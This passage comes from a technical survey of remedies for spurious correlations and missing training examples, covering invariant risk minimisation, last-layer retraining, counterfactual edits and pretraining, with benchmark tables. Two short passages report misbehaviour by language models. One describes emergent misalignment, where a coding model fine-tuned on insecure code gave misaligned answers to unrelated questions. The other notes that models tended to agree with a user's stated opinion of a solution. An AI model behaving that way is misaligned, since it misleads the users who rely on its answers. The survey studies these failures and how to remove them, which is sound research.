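The previous method depends on stopping the first network's training at the right moment. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids that choice by using a fully trained network. This network classifies typical examples by a shared rule but has fitted the exceptions one by one, so a fixed disturbance to the input changes its answer far more often for the exceptions. Rebalancing with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, while using the true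 group labels gave 85.8%.

Inferred labels can also be very inaccurate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested labels from SpRAy, the method that revealed the source tag on horse pictures by automatically grouping heat maps. For some minority groups, only 20% of the labels were correct.

### Invariance across data sources

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses differences between data sources (environments) instead of group labels. Suppose pictures from two countries show equally many cows and camels. In the first country, 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand, while in the second both figures are 90%. A picture with grass then shows a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second, so the best way to use the ground as a cue differs between them. Body shape indicates the animal equally well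 in both. *Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore proposes learning a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

The practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output score, $R^e$ is its error in environment $e$, and $w$ multiplies every score. The derivative is zero if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

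If a network trained on equal amounts of data from both countries uses only the ground, it gives "cow" a probability of 85% when the ground is grass. That is too confident for the first country and not confident enough for the second. With cross-entropy loss, the derivatives for the two countries are about 0.087 and −0.087, so the penalty adds $0.015\lambda$ to the objective. If $\lambda$ is large enough, using body shape gives a lower objective.

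The penalty works only if the correlation differs between environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) emphasises in its tests on text. If 85% of the cows stood on grass in both countries, both derivatives would be zero. Developers also need to know which environment each example came from, but the common practice of shuffling all the data together destroys that information.

Even with varied training environments, a model may still rely on spurious cues. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with unlimited data from each environment. When the inputs are a linear function of the underlying features, IRM finds the intended rule if there are more environments than dimensions of environment-dependent features. With fewer environments, its solution relies on features that change, and a rule using only those features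 can have lower training error than the intended one. Photographs vary in ground, light, weather, camera angle and many other ways, so a handful of countries would rarely provide enough environments.

For non-linear models, they prove that some rules nearly minimise the penalised objective and behave like the intended rule on the training environments, yet behave like ERM almost everywhere in environments that differ enough. If the spurious correlation reverses in those environments, accuracy is close to zero. The objective therefore does not exclude such rules, though the proof does not show that training would find one. Excluding them requires training environments that roughly cover those where the model will be used, so a coverage gap can make this remedy for spurious cues fail.

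*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* adds that IRM with a linear classifier can miss the invariant rule even with infinitely many environments.

### Retraining the last layer

Rebalancing and IRM usually train the whole network, on the assumption that ordinary training leaves it with the wrong features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested that assumption in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then evaluated them on ordinary images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

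| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4% | 94% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet it recognised the birds about as well as the others when the misleading background was removed. It had learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight. The last row shows a coverage gap in the same dataset. A network trained on grey backgrounds had no correlation between background and bird type to learn, but its worst-group accuracy still fell by 20 points on real backgrounds.

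Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps all of a network's layers except the last, which combines their features into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with a logistic regression trained on a small sample with equal numbers from every group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. They drew the balanced sample from the validation set, which competing methods also need for tuning.

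Part of this success may come from pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that placed a handwritten digit above another picture, such as a vehicle. Shah and colleagues had found that networks trained on similar data ignored the vehicles. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, a new last layer could classify the vehicles almost as well as a network trained without digits. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could not do this for vehicles, but it did well when the lower picture was easier to recognise. A follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with features from GroupDRO.

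Other experiments show clearer limits to last-layer retraining. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted cues, each right 95% of the time. Retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network on edited pictures gave 71.3%. The original network had apparently never learned to recognise the animals well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied medical images and concluded that DFR can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Reliance on texture also persists. A new last layer trained on stylised pictures raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues got by training the whole network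 on such pictures.

### Editing the cue in training

The counterfactual edits that reveal a shortcut can also remove it. If developers give every bird in the training set a random background and keep its label, the background no longer predicts the answer. Edits can also create combinations missing from the data, such as waterbirds on land, which rebalancing cannot do because it only reuses existing pictures.

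Developers need a way to change the cue without damaging the intended feature. When the cue is the background, they need to separate the object from its surroundings. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains a detector to do this for all of Waterbirds, using only 287 hand-drawn masks.

### Editing the cue at test time

Many users of large language models cannot retrain them. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each input instead. In one of their tasks, a model reads a biography and decides whether its subject is an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is the subject's gender. Another language model writes a version of the biography for each gender, leaving the job details alone. The classifier gives each version a probability of "attorney", and the method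 averages these probabilities:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x,s)).$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is the text $x$ with the cue set to $s$, $M$ is the model's probability for the label, and the weights $w_s$ sum to 1. The original gender no longer affects the result, as long as the weights do not depend on it.

Matton and colleagues prove that the most accurate predictor of this kind weights each version by how often that gender occurred in the training data among texts with the same job details. In general, nobody can recover those frequencies from the trained model and unlabelled test data. An invented example shows why. Consider two training sets with the same job descriptions for each occupation:

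| | Attorneys per paralegal | Men among attorneys | Men among paralegals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Second set | 2 | 93.3% | 46.7% |

If a biography's job details fit both occupations equally well, a model that has learned either training set perfectly gives "attorney" a probability of 80% for a man and 20% for a woman. The two models also agree on every other biography. But the right weight for the man's version is 1/2 for the first set and 7/9 for the second, so the right average of the two predictions is 50% for the first set and 67% for the second. Unlabelled test biographies do not generally determine the right weight, because they show how often men and women appear now, when the link between gender and occupation may have changed.

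One option is to weight each edited text by the probability the language model assigns it. This works if those probabilities match the training data and the edited versions differ only in the cue. A simpler option is to weight all versions equally. Under Matton and colleagues' assumptions, setting the cue to a given value shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount for every text, so equal weights rank the texts correctly, though the probabilities may be wrong.

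They fine-tuned six language models on data in which the cue was strongly linked to the label, then tested them on data in which the link was reversed. In their second task, the model had to judge a solution to a math problem, and the cue was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The table shows the average AUC when fine-tuning covered the input text as well as the label.

| Method | Solutions | Occupations |
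|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Edits, equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Edits, weighted by the model's probabilities | 0.745 | 0.930 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data instead | 0.688 | 0.938 |

When fine-tuning covered only the labels, the models' text probabilities no longer reflected the training data, and equal weights did better on both tasks. Without any fine-tuning, the models mostly agreed with the user's opinion of a solution, which gave an AUC of 0.113, and equal weights raised it to 0.609. The gain for occupations was small, from 0.762 to 0.792. The method requires users to know the cue and all its possible values, and to run several queries per input.

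### Several cues at once

Waterbirds has one planted cue, but real pictures often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures. Both cues mismatch the car in only 0.25% of the pictures.

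The table shows how accuracy changes, in percentage points from accuracy on familiar data, when one or both cues mislead.

| Method | Cue labels used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
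| GroupDRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Balancing the background made the network far more vulnerable to misleading objects, and balancing the objects made it more vulnerable to misleading backgrounds. Balancing both fixed most of the problem, but subsampling then left so few pictures that accuracy on familiar data fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. JTT failed for a related reason. After one pass through the data, the first network relied mainly on the background, so its mistakes identified pictures with misleading backgrounds. After two passes, its mistakes were more closely related to the object.

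Li and colleagues found an unplanned example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining its last layer on stylised pictures, a remedy for texture bias, slightly increased the watermark's effect on predictions of "carton". Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate last layer on each type of edit and uses another classifier to weight the layers for each picture. Its accuracy losses on UrbanCars were 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Developers must name the cues in advance but need not label them in each picture.

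#### When the edits cover only some cues

Alavi's theory gives an exact condition for this effect in a linear model. Each feature has a strength $s$, which for logistic regression is $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ if the feature agrees with the label with probability $\rho$. Training on edits that randomise a cue removes its influence. If the intended feature points to the right answer, the model classifies a picture correctly when

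$$s_{\text{intended}} + \sum_{\text{helpful cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading cues}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums include only the cues that the edits do not cover.

Suppose a model adds up cues of strength 2 from the car's shape, 1 from the background and 2.5 from the object, and a positive total gives the right answer. When only the object points to the wrong answer, the total is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the model is right. Once edits remove the background's influence, the total is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the model is wrong, even though it gives the object the same weight as before. The accuracy gap can therefore grow without the model relying more on the remaining cue, whereas Li and colleagues interpret a larger gap as greater reliance. A deep network's reliance on that cue may also grow when it retrains.

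The worst case never gets worse in this model. When both cues mislead, removing the background's influence raises the total from −1.5 to −0.5. Covering the object instead would leave a total of at least 2 − 1 = 1, so the predictions for every group would be correct. Developers therefore only need to cover enough cues that the intended feature outweighs the remaining ones.

Alavi tested this on photographs by adding a watermark as a second cue to a version of Waterbirds. Training with random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both cues raised it to 98.2%.

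#### When some edits are wrong

Automatic editors make mistakes, so developers often use a second model, a validator, to reject bad edits. The dangerous error is accepting an edit that changed the intended feature, such as one that turned a landbird into a waterbird but kept the label "landbird". If the intended feature is otherwise always right and the classes are equally common, Alavi's linear model tolerates a share of such edits up to

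$$\delta^{*} = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-R}},$$

where $R$ is the total strength of the uncovered cues. One uncovered cue that is right 90% of the time gives a limit of 10%. With every cue covered, $R$ is 0 and the limit is 50%.

These limits were too high for the photographs, because only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. After seeing the failure, Alavi adjusted the formula to account for unequal class sizes, which lowered the limits to 3% and 21%. When only the background was covered, a 5% rate of bad edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The corrected formula fits these results, but it still needs testing on new data.

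Edits can also fail by leaving the cue in place. Alavi's automatic method used a network's mistakes to propose edits and an image generator to make them. Its edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

### What developers must know in advance

Training data alone is not always enough to identify the spurious feature. Alavi notes that two causal explanations can produce identical training data but differ on which feature will remain reliable. Every remedy therefore relies on outside information or on an assumption about how networks learn. The table lists what each remedy relies on and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Alavi's experiments, which all used the same type of network and optimiser.

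| Remedy | What developers need | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 74.1% |
| JTT | Group labels for a validation set | 80.6% |
| GroupDRO | A group label for every training example | 86.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small sample balanced across groups | 92.2% |
| Exact background swaps | The cue, and a way to change only the cue | 94.0% |
| Generated edits | An image editor and a validator, but no named cue | 80.0% |
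| Subsampling | A group label for every training example | Not tested |
| IRM | The source of each example, and a correlation that varies between sources | Not reported |
| Test-time edits | The cue, all its values and a reliable editor | Not tested |

The exact swaps did best partly because Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so replacing a background repeats the process that created the data, but few spurious cues in real data are that easy to change.

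## Remedies for missing examples, and how remedies compare across both mechanisms

Reweighting can make up for rare examples but not for absent ones. Wiles and colleagues give each training example with attributes $a$ the weight

$$W(a) = \frac{p(a)}{p_{\text{train}}(a)},$$

where $p(a)$ is how common those attributes should be and $p_{\text{train}}(a)$ is how common they are in training. If a third of all pictures should show snow but only 1% of the training pictures do, each picture with snow counts about 33 times. If no training picture shows snow, the formula divides by zero, and there is no picture to carry the extra weight. Even in the 1% case, a set of 1,000 pictures has only ten with snow, and repeating them adds no new snowy scenes.

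Developers therefore have to add information the training set lacks, by collecting the missing examples, altering or generating images, or starting from a network pretrained on a broader dataset.

### New, altered and generated examples

Targeted collection is the most direct remedy. Swapping renditions into CLIP's training data more than doubled its accuracy on them. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, on specialised images. Its accuracy rose from 5% to 91% on camera-trap pictures, from 51% to 95% on tissue images and from 16% to 73% on satellite images. Better coverage may not explain all of this improvement. Fine-tuning may also have taught LLaVA how to answer, since rewording the question alone changed its accuracy on simple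 shapes by up to 37 percentage points. Fine-tuning InstructBLIP, a similar model, raised its accuracy on the camera-trap pictures only from 2% to 12%.

Augmentation makes altered copies of existing pictures, such as crops or recoloured versions. It helps when the alterations resemble the missing variation. Wiles and colleagues found that random colour changes were essential on two datasets of coloured shapes but hurt performance on tissue images, where colour probably carries information about the cells. Inverting the colours helped on two datasets and hurt on three.

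Developers can also train a network to make the alterations. Wiles and colleagues used CycleGAN, an image-translation method, to change one recorded attribute of a picture and leave the rest alone, then trained a classifier on the results. The translator needs examples of every value it has to produce. It can generate missing pictures of cows on snow if the training set shows camels on snow, but not if the training set contains no snow.

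Generators that have learned from other data don't have this limit, but synthetic examples can have side effects. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested fine-tuning on synthetic examples in models that process both pictures and text. Training on examples of some spurious correlations also helped with correlations left out of fine-tuning, but it lowered accuracy on pictures without a misleading cue. The models may have learned to avoid the obvious answer. Mixing in ordinary examples recovered much of the lost accuracy but lost some of the gain.

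### Why pretraining should help only with unfamiliar inputs

Pretraining fills gaps less directly. Developers who fine-tune a network on cows and camels can start with one already trained on millions of varied pictures, which probably include snow, darkness and drawings. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs but doesn't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data.

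Their argument starts with logistic regression. Suppose all the training pictures show daytime scenes, so that a feature measuring darkness is 0 in every one. Let $W_{\text{ref}}$ be the space of directions in which the training inputs vary. If gradient descent starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, it ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^{*}_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

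The first term depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights that lies outside $W_{\text{ref}}$. Training leaves this part unchanged because every update is a weighted sum of training inputs. Darkness is zero in every training input, so its weight keeps its starting value.

For example, suppose body shape indicates the right animal in 73% of the training pictures and the ground does so in 88%, with independent errors. If each feature is +1 when it suggests a cow and −1 when it suggests a camel, training gives them weights of about 1 and 2. Pictures taken at night have a darkness of 1. A random start happens to give darkness a weight of −4, while pretraining has already brought it to 0. A positive score means "cow":

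| Picture | Score from the random start | Score from the pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass by day | 3 | 3 |
| Cow on grass at night | −1 | 3 |
| Cow on sand by day | −1 | −1 |

Pretraining corrects the model's error on the night picture, but it doesn't help with the cow on sand, because the training data alone determine how much weight the model gives to the cow's body and to the ground.

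The theorem gives a different result when the correlation is perfect. If body and ground always agree in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the starting weights determine the difference. The score for a cow on sand is that difference, so pretraining could correct it. (The theorem requires the loss to have a minimum, so this assumes a few wrong labels.) With even one counterexample, the data eventually determine both weights. But only counterexamples change the difference, so if they are 1% of the training set, the difference changes slowly, and the result of a short training run still depends on the starting weights.

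### Testing the idea on neural networks

Deep networks don't separate so neatly into directions that the data determine and directions that the data don't affect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore made four altered versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned two pretrained networks, CLIP and AugReg, on each. They measured effective robustness relative to networks trained from scratch.

| Shift | Training pictures | Test pictures | Effective robustness from pretraining |
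|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have their class's tint, half a random one | Random tints | Close to zero |
| Class frequency | 500 classes are a quarter as common as the other 500 | Frequencies reversed | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No added tint | Random tints | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The first two shifts are in-support, since training included every kind of test picture, and the last two are out-of-support. The two tint experiments make the best comparison because their test pictures have the same random tints. Pretraining helped when tints were new to the network, but not when the network had learned to use them as a cue.

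Results on existing test sets were similar. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained on ImageNet alone. Some of the pretrained networks had a large advantage on sketches. On ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet, none had an advantage of more than 1.8 percentage points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned pictures.

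Cohen-Wang and colleagues also split each test set with a domain classifier, counting a picture as in-support if similar pictures were at least a fifth as common in ImageNet as in the new data. For sketches and other renditions, pretraining helped much more on the out-of-support part, even after they adjusted for difficulty. But only 162 of about 51,000 sketches counted as in-support, so the in-support result for sketches is based on few pictures. On ImageNet-V2, pretraining gave little benefit on either part, although the classifier put 81% of the pictures out-of-support. The researchers suggest these pictures are harder rather than unfamiliar, which means the split does not reliably predict where pretraining will help.

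Fine-tuning may remove some robustness. Fang and colleagues found that CLIP without fine-tuning had an advantage of about 6 points on ImageNet-V2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that such zero-shot models are often more robust than fine-tuned ones but less accurate on familiar data. Averaging the weights or outputs of a zero-shot model and a fine-tuned one can help even against dataset bias, because the zero-shot model was not trained on the biased dataset.

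#### When pretraining adds a cue

A network can also retain cues from pretraining after it is fine-tuned. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a dataset without that class, while a network trained only on the second dataset was not particularly sensitive to them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) similarly argues that correlations language models learn in pretraining carry over into all their later predictions.

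Fine-tuning can introduce new shortcuts, even after broad pretraining. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a case of this. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Removing the unwanted pattern from the training updates eliminated those answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

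### Combining remedies

If pretraining and debiasing correct different errors, using both should help more than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2012 and test images from 2016 and 2017. The network had to work well on the later images and in every region, including regions with few training images. Pretraining and last-layer retraining each improved effective robustness, and combining them improved it most. The two remedies corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either one corrected alone.

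The separation was less clear in a synthetic test that gave every picture both an unreliable tint and an unfamiliar black border. Pretraining and randomising the tints overlapped more in the pictures they corrected, probably because each picture posed both problems. Combining the two remedies gave the highest accuracy on the new data but not the highest effective robustness.

#### A debiased set of 64 portraits

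Pretraining also allows fine-tuning on very little data, and a small dataset is easier to debias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 CelebA portraits of women and used an image editor to make a copy of each with the opposite hair colour, blond or not blond. The editor sometimes changed skin tone and eye colour too, so they kept only the changes inside the hair region. Age, hairstyle and everything else then occurred equally often with both labels.

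The 64 pictures include no men, which leaves a coverage gap but also means that gender cannot act as a cue. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these pictures was accurate and robust, while the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more examples. The pretrained model also generalized better from women to men. In this case, pretraining compensated for the missing men, and the edits removed the cue.

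The experiment took more work than preparing 64 pictures, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the training settings using 32 datasets of that size, drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited pictures. A simpler set of unedited women's portraits, balanced by hair colour, also worked, but less well.

### Three large comparisons

Three benchmarks have compared many remedies across several kinds of shift. Ye and colleagues tested ERM and 15 algorithms designed for OOD data, most of which use differences between training sources, as IRM does. An algorithm scores +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's margin of error, −1 if it is below, and 0 otherwise. The first table covers datasets in which diversity shift dominates. PACS and OfficeHome contain objects in several artistic styles, Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures, and Camelyon17 contains tissue images.

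| Algorithm | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 82.8% | 62.9% | 43.6% | 94.9% | 71.1% | +2 |
| MMD | 81.7% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 94.9% | 69.7% | +2 |
| SagNet | 81.6% | 62.7% | 42.3% | 95.0% | 70.4% | +1 |
| ERM | 81.5% | 63.3% | 42.6% | 94.7% | 70.5% | 0 |
| IGA | 80.9% | 63.6% | 41.3% | 95.1% | 70.2% | 0 |
| CORAL | 81.6% | 63.8% | 38.3% | 94.2% | 69.5% | 0 |
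| IRM | 81.1% | 63.0% | 42.0% | 95.0% | 70.3% | −1 |
| VREx | 81.8% | 63.5% | 40.7% | 94.1% | 70.0% | −1 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 95.2% | 68.9% | −1 |
| ERDG | 80.5% | 63.0% | 41.3% | 95.5% | 70.1% | −2 |
| DANN | 81.1% | 62.9% | 39.5% | 94.9% | 69.6% | −2 |
| MTL | 81.2% | 62.9% | 38.9% | 95.0% | 69.5% | −2 |
| Mixup | 79.8% | 63.3% | 39.8% | 94.6% | 69.4% | −2 |
| ANDMask | 79.5% | 62.0% | 39.8% | 95.3% | 69.2% | −2 |
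| ARM | 81.0% | 63.2% | 39.4% | 93.5% | 69.3% | −3 |
| MLDG | 73.0% | 52.4% | 27.4% | 91.2% | 61.0% | −4 |

Correlation shift dominates in the datasets of the second table:

| Algorithm | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VREx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |
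| MTL | 29.3% | 87.0% | 70.6% | 0 |
| ERDG | 31.6% | 84.5% | 72.7% | 0 |
| ARM | 34.6% | 86.6% | 67.3% | 0 |
| MMD | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
| RSC | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
| IGA | 29.7% | 86.2% | 71.0% | −1 |
| CORAL | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% | −1 |
| Mixup | 27.6% | 87.5% | 72.5% | −1 |
| MLDG | 32.7% | 85.4% | 66.6% | −1 |
| SagNet | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% | −2 |
| ANDMask | 27.2% | 86.2% | 71.2% | −2 |
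| DANN | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% | −3 |

Five algorithms have a positive score in one table, and none has a positive score in both, but the scores exaggerate this pattern. ERM's margin of error on PACS was 0.0, so SagNet got a point there for a lead of 0.1 percentage points. MMD shares the top score in the first table although its average is below ERM's. In the second table, VREx and GroupDRO got points only on coloured digits and did no better than ERM on CelebA and NICO. The clearest finding is that specialised algorithms rarely beat ordinary training by much on real photographs.

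Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Learned augmentation was best for spurious correlations, and pretraining was best for low-data drift, where some attribute values are rare. For values absent from training, pretraining and standard augmentation (random crops and colour changes) ranked highest overall. But pretraining did best only on the simpler datasets of shapes and toys. On tissue images, augmentation and DANN, which trains a network to discard information about each picture's source, did better. Results also depended on which attribute the model had to predict. On one dataset of coloured shapes, every method was almost perfectly accurate on unseen shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not on unseen colours when the task was to name the shape.

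Jeon and colleagues tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, training over 100,000 models in total. Many of the pairs combined several shifts. Spurious correlation was the hardest shift, and adding another shift to it hardly lowered accuracy further. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others. The table gives average accuracy for networks trained from scratch and networks pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers chose the shifts in the controlled datasets. The real-world datasets contain camera-trap, satellite and tissue images.

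| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ResNet-18) | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Debiasing methods | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Worst-group methods | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Generalisation from one source | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
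| OOD methods, including IRM | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

Pretraining raised the accuracy of ordinary training on the controlled datasets by 19 points. Among pretrained networks, augmentation was the only type of method that did better on average than ordinary training on these datasets.

#### Why spurious correlation came out hardest

The design of the tests probably explains part of this ranking. In one dataset, the network has to name one of three shapes, each shown in one of three colours, and the test set contains all nine combinations equally often. If each shape has its own colour in training, two thirds of the test pictures contradict that pairing. If one colour is missing from training instead, only a third of the test pictures show the missing colour.

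The training sets also contained very few counterexamples. Jeon and colleagues set the share at 1%, but the training sets for a spurious correlation had only 1,091, 227, 127, 97 and 65 pictures. The largest set therefore had about 11 counterexamples, and each of the others had about two or fewer. These tests are close to a perfect correlation, where a combination is missing entirely, so we can infer little from their difficulty about a dataset with hundreds of counterexamples.

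### Whether remedies are specific to one mechanism

Different baselines explain much of the disagreement between Jeon and colleagues and Ye and colleagues. Jeon's team measured most improvements against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, often on a few hundred images or fewer. Anything that helps a network learn from so little data will raise accuracy under every shift. Augmentation also raised accuracy when training and test data had the same distribution, so its gains do not show that it corrects either mechanism.

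On five of their seven datasets, Ye and colleagues compared the algorithms with an ERM network already pretrained on ImageNet, which had much of this general benefit. The specialised algorithms added only small and inconsistent gains. Pretraining and suitable augmentation are therefore worth trying whatever the diagnosis. Few of the specialised algorithms in these benchmarks reliably beat ERM on either mechanism, so whether each suits one mechanism remains open. The satellite images are better evidence that remedies are specific to a mechanism, since pretraining and last-layer retraining corrected largely different errors there.

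### Whether pretraining helps against spurious cues

Here the studies differ in what they measured as well as in their baselines:

| Study | Baseline | Measure | Counterexamples in training | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Networks trained from scratch with equal accuracy on familiar data | Effective robustness | Half the pictures had random tints | Close to none |
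| Wiles and colleagues | ResNet trained from scratch, with rare combinations oversampled | Accuracy | Varied, but always at least one | A gain on average, none on tissue images |
| Jeon and colleagues | ResNet-18 trained from scratch | Accuracy | 1% | A gain |
| Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18, usually already pretrained | Accuracy | Varied by dataset | Not tested |

A network can gain accuracy without gaining effective robustness. Suppose networks trained from scratch score 82% on new data if they score 90% on familiar data, and 88% if they score 95%. If pretraining moves a network from the first pair of scores to the second, its accuracy on new data rises by 6 points. Its effective robustness is still zero, because it does no better on new data than a network trained from scratch with the same accuracy on familiar data.

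The number of counterexamples also matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the tint cue and found one exception to their rule. Pretraining improved effective robustness when 90% of the training pictures had their class's tint. They suggest that the pretrained networks learned more from the few pictures with random tints. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) had given a similar explanation for text. Pretrained models such as BERT resisted spurious cues by generalising from a small number of counterexamples, but did as badly as models trained from scratch when counterexamples were scarce.

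Pretraining therefore seems to help most when there are enough counterexamples for a pretrained network to learn from but too few for one trained from scratch. No study has measured the limits of that range, which probably depend on the task. The 1% in Jeon's benchmark doesn't establish them either, because training sets that small would favour a pretrained network even without a spurious cue.

Jeon and colleagues also tested large models such as CLIP and GPT-4o without fine-tuning, and the results support the view that pretraining leaves the bias in place. These models never learned from the biased training sets, so the type of shift in those sets does not affect their accuracy. Most networks that were pretrained and then fine-tuned were more accurate than these models when attribute values were rare or missing, but less accurate when the training set had a spurious correlation. *Generative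 Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares ordinary and generative classifiers on CelebA. A generative classifier models what pictures of each class look like and picks the class that fits best. Pretraining an ordinary classifier on ImageNet helped, but did not significantly close the gap in effective robustness to a generative classifier trained from scratch.

### From diagnosis to first remedy

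| Diagnosis | First remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a known cue, and training includes a fair number of counterexamples | Rebalance the groups, or retrain the last layer on balanced data | Strong on standard datasets such as Waterbirds, weaker for cues nobody recorded |
| The model relies on a known cue, and counterexamples are very rare or absent | Edit the cue, or collect counterexamples | Moderate: learned edits did best in Wiles and colleagues' tests, but bad edits do harm |
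| A whole domain is missing | Add examples from that domain | Strong for renditions, where researchers controlled the training data |
| A domain is missing and developers cannot collect examples | Fine-tune a broadly pretrained model | Moderate: large gains on sketches, inconsistent ones on tissue and camera-trap images |
| Some attribute values are rare | Use pretraining, then augmentation that imitates the missing variation | Moderate: best on average, but not on every dataset |
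| Both mechanisms contribute | Combine a pretrained model with last-layer retraining or a small debiased dataset | Tentative: mainly one set of satellite images and one of portraits |

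## Which mechanism dominates in large language and vision-language models

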